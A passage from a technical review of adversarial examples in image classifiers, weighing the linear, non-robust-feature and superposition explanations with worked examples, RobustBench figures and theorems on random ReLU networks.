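The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe arises only when features differ in strength, and in this model they don't. For attacks in other norms, the way a classifier spreads its weights matters as well as the angle. Vilucchio and colleagues note that a defender usually can't choose how closely the weights match the true ones, but can penalise the weights using the norm dual to the attack norm.

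Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculates how the errors change during training, when each step uses one new example. The analysis covers logistic regression, but its most detailed results concern linear regression with squared error. An L2 attack turns the squared error into

(|error| + ε‖w‖₂)² = error² + 2ε · |error| · ‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂²

The last two terms penalise large weights, and the first of these does so more strongly when the error is large. Adversarial training therefore behaves like ordinary regression with an L2 penalty whose strength changes as the model learns. If training converges, the final weights match those from ordinary regression with a fixed L2 penalty, whose strength Sabelli's equations determine.

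Sabelli also finds that training under attack is harder to control. In ordinary regression on noiseless data, a small enough constant step size brings the weights steadily closer to the best ones, but no constant step size guarantees this under attack. This is probably because ordinary updates shrink to zero as the model fits every example, whereas the attack leaves some error on every example unless all the weights are zero. The trainer therefore has to reduce the step size as training goes on.

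## Does linearity explain why deep networks fail?

The formulas for the smallest flipping change hold for linear classifiers. A deep network's scores can bend many times between two inputs, so the same reasoning need not apply to it. Yet similarly small changes fool deep networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled them ostriches. Over 64 photographs, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.7 brightness steps out of 255.

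### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that classifies new images well can misclassify images almost identical to them. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely rare but close to every input, like fractions among the real numbers. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is practically never a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. A classifier that made mistakes only on fractions would pass every random test and still have mistakes near every input. Tanay and Griffin objected that this doesn't explain why training would produce such pockets.

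Szegedy and colleagues' own measurements on MNIST digits also count against the guess. The table shows the average root-mean-square change per pixel that fooled each classifier.

| Classifier | Test error | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weakest weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
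| Softmax on features from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A linear classifier has no pockets of misclassified inputs, because its decision boundaries are flat. The first two networks were far more accurate than the linear classifier but about as easy to fool, so their vulnerability doesn't require boundaries more complex than flat ones.

Random sampling around an image rarely finds a mistake, which the pockets were supposed to explain. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, about five times the size of the attacks, made the two networks misclassify only 4% to 5% of images. A flat boundary would also explain this, because most of the random changes cancel out. The noise typically moves an image only 0.3 towards or away from a flat boundary, while the attacks had an average L2 length of 1.6 to 1.8.

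### Too linear to resist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they are too linear, which is nearly the opposite of the pocket explanation. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because networks that behave almost linearly are easier to train. Even the older sigmoid units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve, work best on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

If linearity explains why deep networks fail, researchers should find that a single step computed from the gradient is enough to fool a network, and that wrong answers fill broad regions of input space. Models whose units are less linear should resist attacks better. Different networks should also make the same mistakes, because each would resemble the linear classifier that fits the same data.

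Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on GoogLeNet, a large network for ImageNet photographs. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, it changed the label of a photograph. That was a single picture, and they gave no success rate for GoogLeNet. They did give error rates for smaller models:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
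|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so a maxout network is piecewise linear. The CIFAR-10 images had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after rescaling, so an ε of 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation.

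Goodfellow and colleagues took these error rates as evidence that the networks behave linearly. The rates show that the gradient at the original image usually points in a harmful direction. This is weaker than linearity, since FGSM is exact for logistic regression even though its loss is nonlinear.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots how a maxout network's ten class scores change along the attack direction. The experiment starts from an image of a 4 and adds larger and larger multiples of the FGSM perturbation, in both directions. The network was right only in a narrow range around the original image, and beyond it the wrong classes stayed ahead over a wide range of ε. If the adversarial examples had filled only a small pocket, the correct class would have regained the top score on the other side of it. The scores also followed long straight segments. Their length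 supports the linear explanation, but their straightness is weak evidence because a maxout network produces straight segments along any line. The plot covers only one image.

Averaging several networks did not remove most adversarial examples, which suggests that they don't come from the quirks of individual networks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and averaged their answers. FGSM against the whole group caused an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations computed for just one member still caused 87.9%. Training a model on what the images look like as well as on their labels did not help either. One such model had an error rate of 0.88% on clean digits but misclassified 97.5% under attack.

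### Models that lose confidence

Goodfellow and colleagues used a radial basis function (RBF) network to test whether less linear models resist adversarial examples. Each unit in the network stores a point μ. Its output is highest at μ and falls towards zero as the input moves away in any direction. A linear score, by contrast, keeps rising as the input moves further along the weight vector, even when the input no longer resembles the training data.

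FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave the RBF network an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks naturally immune, in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. This helps only if a system can reject or double-check uncertain inputs. Otherwise, a spam message that fools a filter still gets through, however low the filter's confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report the RBF network's error rate on clean images, so it's hard to tell how much the attack raised it.

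The contrast was clearer on images of pure random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues counted a mistake whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%.

| Model | Mistakes on random noise | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Linear softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none made |

Confident mistakes on random noise fit the idea that linear parts make a model overconfident far from its training data. But adversarial examples are very close to real images, so a model can handle noise well and still misclassify them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network that made no mistakes on random noise, but a single FGSM step from a noise image still caused an error.

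Goodfellow and colleagues found no practical way to use radial basis function (RBF) units in deep networks. An RBF unit recognises only inputs close to its stored point, so it generalises poorly. The researchers also tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted its training data badly. They suspected a general conflict between making a model easy to train and making it hard to fool.

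### Why networks share mistakes

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network raised the second one's error rate only to 5.9%. When they enlarged these perturbations from an average of 0.062 per pixel to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of 2.7%.

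A longer attack is more likely to fool a second linear classifier as well as the first. Suppose the two classifiers have the same L2 margin at an image, and the angle between their weight vectors is φ. The smallest attack on the first moves the second one's score only a fraction cos φ of the way to zero, so it has to be 1/cos φ times as long to fool both. Increasing an attack's length from 0.062 to 0.1, a factor of 1.6, is enough if φ is less than about 52 degrees. Two random directions in 784 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so a 43% error rate suggests that the two networks had learned substantially similar weights, at least locally.

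Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that all these networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, which would explain why models also tend to agree on the wrong class. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network.

| Share of cases with the maxout network's wrong class | Linear softmax | RBF network |
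|---|---|---|
| All the maxout network's mistakes | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only images that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The second row is the fairer comparison because the first mostly reflects how often each model makes mistakes. The linear classifier agreed with the maxout network far more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts.

The level of agreement to expect by chance is less clear. With nine wrong digits to choose from, independent random guesses would match 11% of the time, but mistakes on handwritten digits are not spread evenly. Almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The RBF network's 54.3% may therefore come from the digits themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded instead that the RBF network has a strong linear component too, because it matched the linear classifier's wrong class about as often, 53.6%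 of the time. If even a model chosen for its nonlinearity counts as partly linear, the test can't separate the effect of linearity from that of the digits. They did acknowledge that linear behaviour doesn't account for all the shared mistakes.

Szegedy and colleagues' measurements also suggest that deep networks resemble linear classifiers only to a limited degree. The smallest perturbations that fooled the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay fooled their two ordinary networks only 2% to 4% of the time. Those for the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay fooled the networks 47% to 48% of the time, but were more than twice as large.

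### DeepFool: the linear formula, repeated

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, assumes only that a network is roughly linear over a short distance. It approximates the network with the linear classifier that has the same scores and gradients at the current input, uses the multi-class margin formula to find that classifier's nearest boundary, and moves the input there. Because the network is not exactly linear, the input may not have crossed the network's actual boundary. DeepFool repeats these steps from the new input until the label changes.

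Suppose a two-class model has two features and the score x₁² + x₂² − 1, so its boundary is a circle of radius 1. At the input (2, 0), the score is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0).

| Step | Input before | Score | Length of gradient | Move | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | (1.25, 0) |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | (1.025, 0) |
| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.025 | (1.0003, 0) |

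Applying the linear formula once leaves the input a quarter of the distance short of the boundary, but applying it three times puts the input almost exactly on it. Repeating the formula this way is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. A slightly longer final step takes the input across the boundary.

The perturbation is the smallest possible here because the shortest route to the circle lies along the line through its centre. On a real network, DeepFool may reach a boundary point that is not the nearest, so the size of its perturbation is only an upper bound on the smallest change. DeepFool's usefulness shows that linear approximations work when an attacker keeps recomputing them, but not that a single approximation made at the original image holds all the way to the boundary.

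### Bends along the way

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this. Their program follows a straight line between two inputs through a piecewise-linear network, layer by layer, and records where each ReLU switches on or off. This finds every point on the line where the network bends. Between neighbouring points, the network's scores are exactly linear.

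They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM examples that the network classified differently. If a network were linear over that distance, each line would lie within one piece, but the lines crossed many. In one set of normally trained networks, the median FGSM line had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction, and the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.76 for the middle half of the lines. So for most images, the scores bend more often along the attack direction than along a random one.

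Many bends would not matter if each were slight, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image, which FGSM uses, with the gradients further along the line. The average error was over 250%. They concluded that this falsified the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

Their measurements refute the idea that one linear function describes a network all the way from the image to the adversarial example. But FGSM can work well even when the gradient changes a lot. Suppose a score's gradient is (3, −2, 0.1) at the original image and (1.2, −5, −0.3) after a bend. The entries change by 60%, 150% and 400%, or about 200% on average. FGSM moves the features in the directions (1, −1, 1), which raises the score at a rate of 3 + 2 + 0.1 = 5.1 before the bend and 1.2 + 5 − 0.3 = 5.9 after it. The rate after the bend is only 16% higher than the linear prediction, because the large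 entries keep their signs. Comparing the predicted and actual changes in the scores would have tested the linear explanation more directly.

They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line of the same length. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are "too linear", because if excess linearity caused the vulnerability, the more robust networks should have been less linear.

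By the margin formula, the size of the smallest attack depends on how steep the score is compared with its distance from zero. For example, the scores 1 + 10x and 1 + 0.1x are both linear and both equal 1 at x = 0, but the first reaches zero after a change of 0.1 and the second only after a change of 10. Linearity makes the smallest attack easy to compute, but a network can be both very linear and very robust if its scores change slowly as the input changes.

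### One step or many

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM with a smaller step α:

new input = clip(current input + α · sign(gradient of the loss at the current input))

If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip operation moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. For a two-class logistic regression, the sign of the gradient never changes, so with enough steps PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that PGD typically fools deep networks more often than FGSM does. Much of that advantage comes from the nonlinearity of the network's scores, which FGSM does not account for.

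The difference between linear classifiers and deep networks matters most for defenders. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of clean digits and FGSM examples, which they recomputed as the network changed. Its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The training also helped slightly on clean digits, where a larger network averaged 0.78% error with adversarial training and 1.14% without it. But they tested the network's resistance only with one-step attacks, the kind it had trained on. Such an attack is the worst case for a two-class linear classifier but not necessarily for a network, so 17.9% is only a lower limit on the error that an attacker could cause.

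Training on one-step attacks can even produce a network that resists those attacks without being robust. Suppose one feature can change by up to 8, and the loss is 0.1 with no change, 3 at a change of 4, and 0.1 again at a change of 8. The gradient at the original input points toward higher loss, so FGSM takes the full step to 8, where the loss is low. Training uses only that point, so it leaves the high loss at 4 in place. An attacker who takes steps of 2 reaches 4 after two steps. Networks trained only on one-step attacks sometimes develop this kind of curvature. They then withstand FGSM but fail almost completely against PGD, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

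Other defences have looked strong for a similar reason. One example is defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) examined why earlier attacks failed against it and used stronger attacks to show that it gives only limited protection.

### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to change

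A rival explanation puts the cause in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. Networks use these patterns because training rewards accuracy, but people don't notice them. On this view, an adversarial perturbation replaces one class's faint patterns with those of another.

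In their best-known experiment, they altered each training image so that a network assigned it to a wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly all of these labels look wrong. According to Gorton and Lewis's summary, a new network trained on the altered images and their new labels still learns to classify ordinary images correctly.

A linear classifier can do the same. Take the earlier data with one strong feature, whose mean is 1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features with means of 0.03 or −0.03. Shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class and swap all the labels. The weak features now agree with the new labels, while the strong feature points the wrong way. The best linear classifier for this collection gives each weak feature a weight of 0.03 and the strong feature a weight of −1. On ordinary data with the correct labels, its average score is

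10,000 × 0.03² − 1² = 8

with a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16, so it is right 99.4% of the time. A person who looked only at the strong feature would disagree with 84% of the labels it had trained on.

In this example, the two explanations are compatible. The weak features are non-robust features, and a linear classifier becomes vulnerable by adding them up. The explanations have different implications for deep networks. If linearity causes the failures, a suitable nonlinear model could be both accurate and robust, whereas if useful but fragile patterns cause them, any model trained only for accuracy will learn those patterns. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial data supports the second view, since it applies to all classifiers.

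The non-robust features may also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. Networks trained on similar images learn the same fragile patterns, so reversing those patterns fools all of them. This could explain the RBF network's 54.3% agreement with the maxout network without assuming that the RBF network behaves linearly.

But some adversarial perturbations don't use patterns that predict the class. When Tanay and Griffin trained a classifier on whitened digits, tiny perturbations in directions that contained only rounding errors could flip its decisions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the account also gives few numerical predictions about which perturbation will work on a given network.

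### More concepts than dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues look for the cause in how a network represents concepts. A layer may represent more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction in the space of those numbers and letting some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works as long as few concepts are present at once, but each concept that is present slightly changes the readings of others.

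Suppose a network must identify the strongest of four concepts, A, B, C and D, but its middle layer has only two numbers. It gives A the direction (1, 0), B the direction (0, 1), C the direction (−1, 0) and D the direction (0, −1). The first number is then A's strength minus C's, and the second is B's minus D's. The scores for A and B are these two numbers, and the scores for C and D are their negatives.

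| | A | B | C | D | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Altered input | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The attacker changes three strengths by 0.04. A is still the strongest concept, but the network now outputs B because the small amount of C lowers A's score. If the middle layer had four numbers, one for each concept, the scores would equal the strengths, so any change that altered the network's output would also alter the correct answer.

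Both layers of this network are linear, so together they form a linear classifier. It compares A with B using the weights (1, −1, −1, 1), while the correct comparison uses (1, −1, 0, 0). The angle between these vectors is 45 degrees. As in Vilucchio and colleagues' analysis, this error in the weights lets an attacker flip the decision without changing the correct label. Superposition therefore complements the linear explanation by giving a possible reason for a network's weights to be wrong. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, while the overlap between concepts determines which directions are vulnerable.

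They trained two-layer networks of this kind with between 6 and 90 classes and a middle layer with a third as many numbers as classes. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those that the overlaps predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The two-class L2 formula leads us to expect this for a linear network. More tellingly, when the middle layer had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples that left the correct class unchanged.

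Their networks also suggest a different cause of shared mistakes. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged the concepts differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When the inputs were correlated in a fixed pattern, they learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the last one. An attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of other classes, such as ships and horses. Stevinson and colleagues predicted these side effects from the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers but only 0.16 when it had ten. Since attacks still succeeded on the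 networks with ten numbers, overlap in this layer can't be the only weakness. The network with two numbers also classified clean images poorly, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for ten. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 concepts into 20 numbers and then recover them. When each concept was present less often, the networks packed in more concepts and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made them represent fewer concepts.

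Nobody can count the concepts in a full-sized network directly, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's numbers from a small set of active directions. It reconstructed the layers of ResNet18, an image network, more accurately when ResNet18 had been adversarially trained. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since overlapping concepts are harder to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, an ordinary image activated 126 directions on average, an FGSM example 128 and a PGD example 351. PGD's repeated steps seem to exploit something in the deeper layers that FGSM's single step does not.

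Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other change that would have improved the reconstruction. But non-robust features may provide another explanation. If adversarial training makes a network ignore thousands of these fragile patterns, the network has less to represent and the autoencoder's task becomes easier. Less superposition would then be a consequence of robustness, not its cause. To decide between these accounts, researchers would have to change superposition directly in a full-sized network, and Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for doing so.

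### How robust the best image classifiers are

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. Its main test for CIFAR-10 allows an L-infinity change of 8/255, which means each pixel value can change by up to eight brightness steps. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this list, the newest from 2024. The table shows four entries as of April 2026.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
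|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust training with extra images, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| WideResNet-94-16, best listed model, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The first and third networks have the same architecture, but under attack one misclassifies every image while the other gets about 60% right. Robustness therefore depends heavily on how a network is trained, and the linear parts of its design do not determine it. The attacks still fool the best listed model on about one in five of the images it normally classifies correctly.

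Much of the progress has come with more data. The best CIFAR-10 model listed on RobustBench was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set. All of the top ten either used millions of synthetic images or built on a model that did. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness requires far more training examples than ordinary accuracy. Performance is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equally small photographs. The best model listed for it has a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%.

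These robust accuracies are upper limits, because RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that may miss some adversarial examples. RobustBench's maintainers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, so that developers can't succeed just by tuning a model against AutoAttack. One 2024 model would have led the CIFAR-10 list with 75.3% under AutoAttack, but another attack lowered this to 73.1%. An older defence similarly fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. Three other published defences on the list have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 0.3%.

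## What has been proved about networks that are nearly linear?

Mathematicians have proved a version of the linear explanation for networks with random weights, which every network has before training. The scores of these networks are close to linear over a distance long enough to reach the decision boundary. Mathematicians have proved much less about trained networks.

### A linear approximation with a known error

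Near an input x, the score f of a two-class network is approximately

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score at x, which takes the place of a linear classifier's weight vector. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from a bound on the error of this approximation. The error is at most the length of δ times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x. How quickly the gradient changes is the curvature of f, which is zero for a linear classifier.

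Suppose the gradient has length G at x and changes by at most a fraction ρ of G nearby. The smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary then lies between

|f(x)| / (G(1 + ρ)) and |f(x)| / (G(1 − ρ))

as long as the bound on the gradient holds out to the larger distance. If the score is 2, G is 4 and ρ is 25%, the linear formula gives 0.5 and the true value is between 0.4 and 0.67. A network is nearly linear in this sense if ρ is small all the way to the boundary.

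### Two-layer networks with random weights

The simplest proof comes from Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. Their network has k hidden units and the score

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k

Here ψ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU, and each aᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each wᵢ is a random weight vector of length about 1. The input has d features of typical size 1, so its length is √d.

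Each wᵢ·x is then typically about 1 in size. The coin tosses make most of the k terms cancel, leaving a sum of about √k, and dividing by √k gives a score of about 1. The gradient's length is also about 1, for the same reason. Flipping the sign therefore takes a step of length about 1, which is only 1/√d of the input's length.

This works only if the gradient stays nearly the same over that step. For a smooth ψ, the curvature is also a sum of k terms with random signs, so the terms mostly cancel. Even in the worst direction, the curvature is only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

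For the ReLU, the score and the gradient's length both have a typical size of √½, or 0.71. With 10,000 features, the input has length 100, and a change about 1% as long is typically enough to flip the classification. A linear classifier with random weights is just as easy to flip, so the hidden layer gives no protection.

Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the attacker can use the same pattern, the sum of all the vectors aᵢwᵢ, for every input to a random ReLU network. About half the units are active at any input, and the gradient there is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over those units. Moving along the pattern changes the score 0.71 times as fast as moving along the gradient, so the attack must be about 1.4 times as long. The attacker adds the pattern to inputs with negative scores and subtracts it from the rest, as in the attack on handwritten 3s and 7s.

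In simulations of networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 features and units, a step along the gradient flipped the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples tested. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were wide enough.

### Width, depth and convolutions

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) contains the first theorem of this kind. The proof shows that the gradient's length never falls below a fixed value near the input, so an attacker who keeps following the gradient keeps changing the score at a steady rate, even if the gradient changes direction. The proof therefore doesn't require the gradient to stay nearly constant.

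Later papers relaxed the conditions on the network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* covers many more combinations of layer widths, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) allows a wide choice of non-linear functions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extend the results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image.

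| Theorem | Random network | Main conditions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Follow the gradient |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth | Width not exponential in d; for ReLU, width also somewhat above d | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
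| Daniely | Convolutional ReLU, fixed depth | Many channels | Proved to exist, but no method for finding it |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | Width cannot grow much from layer to layer | One gradient step |

All of these results except Daniely's guarantee an attack about 1/√d of the input's length, apart from logarithmic factors. Daniely's guarantee depends mainly on the number of channels, which is how many numbers are stored at each position. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorem gives no useful limit for photographs. Daniely and Mehalel prove a guarantee that again depends on the total number of features, but their result also requires the number of channels to exceed a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.

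Daniely's proof uses symmetry instead of near-linearity. If the network's non-linear functions are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output, then as many inputs have a positive score as a negative one. A random first layer also treats all rotations of the input alike. Nearly every input is then close to one whose score has the opposite sign, as on the high-dimensional sphere. Only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any weights.

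These theorems apply only up to a limited depth. The perturbation that Bartlett and colleagues guarantee will work grows as layers are added, and they prove that extremely deep random ReLU networks have no adversarial examples. Each layer makes different inputs more alike. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after the first wide layer and 60 degrees apart after the second. Once the depth reaches d³, where d is the input dimension, and the layers are wide enough, the score is almost the same for every input of a given length. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it puts every input in one class. For MNIST images, d³ is about 480 million layers, so the result does not apply directly to networks in use.

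### Nearly flat boundaries

These theorems all concern networks that classify no better than chance. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) assume that the decision boundary is nearly flat but assume nothing about the weights, so their theorem also applies to trained networks that meet this condition.

An attacker may be restricted to combining m randomly chosen directions out of d. This ranges from random noise at m = 1 to an ordinary attack at m = d. If the smallest ordinary attack on a linear classifier has length r, the restricted attacker needs a change of length about √(d/m) · r. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the smallest ordinary attack.

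To see how flat the boundary has to be, suppose it curves like a sphere of radius R. Over a sideways distance L, it departs from a plane by about L²/(2R). The restricted attacker moves about √(d/m) · r sideways, so the departure is about dr²/(2mR). The departure is much smaller than r only if R is much larger than dr/(2m). The theorem requires a radius of at least 5dr/m, which is 500 times r when the attacker has 1% of the dimensions.

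Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four trained image networks, with the restricted attacks using between 1% and 25% of the dimensions. The average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10. They could not measure the curvature itself, but the boundaries between pairs of classes looked almost straight in two-dimensional slices along random directions. The boundaries may curve more in other directions.

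Franceschi and colleagues later extended their noise results from linear classifiers to boundaries that are nearly flat but have corners, such as those of ReLU networks. The extended results require only that the boundary near x lie between two parallel planes that are close together. In the formula, the gradient at the nearest boundary point replaces the weight vector.

These results concern the ratio between two kinds of attack and don't explain why the smallest attack is short.

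### What training leaves unchanged

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. A very wide network can train successfully while its weights barely change, which researchers call lazy training. A calculation suggests that such a network stays vulnerable to adversarial examples.

For the random two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 features and an input of length 100, the gradient of the score with respect to all the hidden weights has a length of about 71. Training can raise the score by 1 by moving the weights a total distance of about 0.014 (1/71). This changes the gradient with respect to the input by at most about 0.01, compared with its original length of 0.71.

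To change the scores of 100 perpendicular training inputs by 1 each, the weights must move ten times as far, and the gradient can then change by about 0.1. The gradient's length is still at least 0.6, so an input with a final score of 1 is no more than about 1.6 from the boundary. The argument assumes that few units switch on or off, and it weakens as the number of training examples approaches the number of features. The weights of many practical networks also move much further than this.

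Training can leave some of the initial random weights unchanged even if it moves the others a long way. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weight vectors. If all the inputs lie in 2,500 of the 10,000 dimensions, the weights in the other 7,500 never change, unless the trainer adds a penalty that shrinks them.

In a linear classifier whose random starting weights have length 1, the part of the weights that training leaves unchanged has length about 0.87. An input with a score of 3 is then at most 3.5 from the boundary, however well the classifier fits the data. Here the random starting weights cause the boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin described.

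### Small weights and fragile networks

Daniely reports that both Vardi and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues have proved that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. Vardi and colleagues, and later Frei and colleagues, traced the problem to the kind of solutions gradient descent tends to find. This tendency can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the training data equally well.

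For example, suppose there are 100 training inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions, all perpendicular to each other and half in each class. Any two are about 141 apart, so the classes are well separated. The table compares three ReLU networks that give every training input a score of exactly 1 in favour of its class.

| Hidden units | Sum of squared weights | Fall in score per unit of attack | Smallest change to reach the boundary |
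|---|---|---|---|
| One per class | 0.28 | 0.10 | 10 |
| One per training input | 2 | 0.07 | 14 |
| One per training input, with a threshold | 4 | 0.02 | 50 |

In the network with one unit per class, each unit's weights are proportional to the sum of that class's 50 input patterns. The attacker can remove a little of each of these patterns and add a little of each of the other class's 50. Each change is small, but the unit adds up their effects, as a linear classifier adds up weak features. Splitting the patterns between separate units helps little, because the output layer still adds up the effects.

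With a threshold, a unit stays at zero unless the input contains at least half of its pattern. Small amounts of other patterns then have no effect, and the attacker has to remove half of the original input.

Training favours the fragile network because it has the smallest weights. Like logistic regression on separable data, two-layer ReLU networks tend towards the largest margin for a given size of weights if training goes on long enough. Of all two-layer ReLU networks without constants that score at least 1 on these inputs, those with the smallest sum of squared weights compute the same scores as the one in the table's first row. Gradient descent may not find the very smallest weights, but nothing in the ordinary loss rewards it for adding thresholds. (The table leaves out the thresholds themselves, which would make the robust network's weights look even larger.)

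More training inputs make the fragile network easier to fool. With m perpendicular inputs in d dimensions, the smallest change that flips the network's classification has size √(d/m). For d = 10,000, that size falls from 10 to 2 when m rises from 100 to 2,500.

Daniely and Schacham tested networks with two to eight layers that were trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, the square root of the number of pixels, and found that a change of a few units was enough to flip the network's answer on most of 1,000 images. Their theorem gives the same order of magnitude for networks with random weights, but it doesn't cover these trained networks.

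### Steep gradients after training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how closely vulnerability follows the size of the gradient in trained networks. A small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient. If half the training inputs are clean and half attacked, adversarial training therefore amounts to adding ε/2 times that norm to the ordinary loss.

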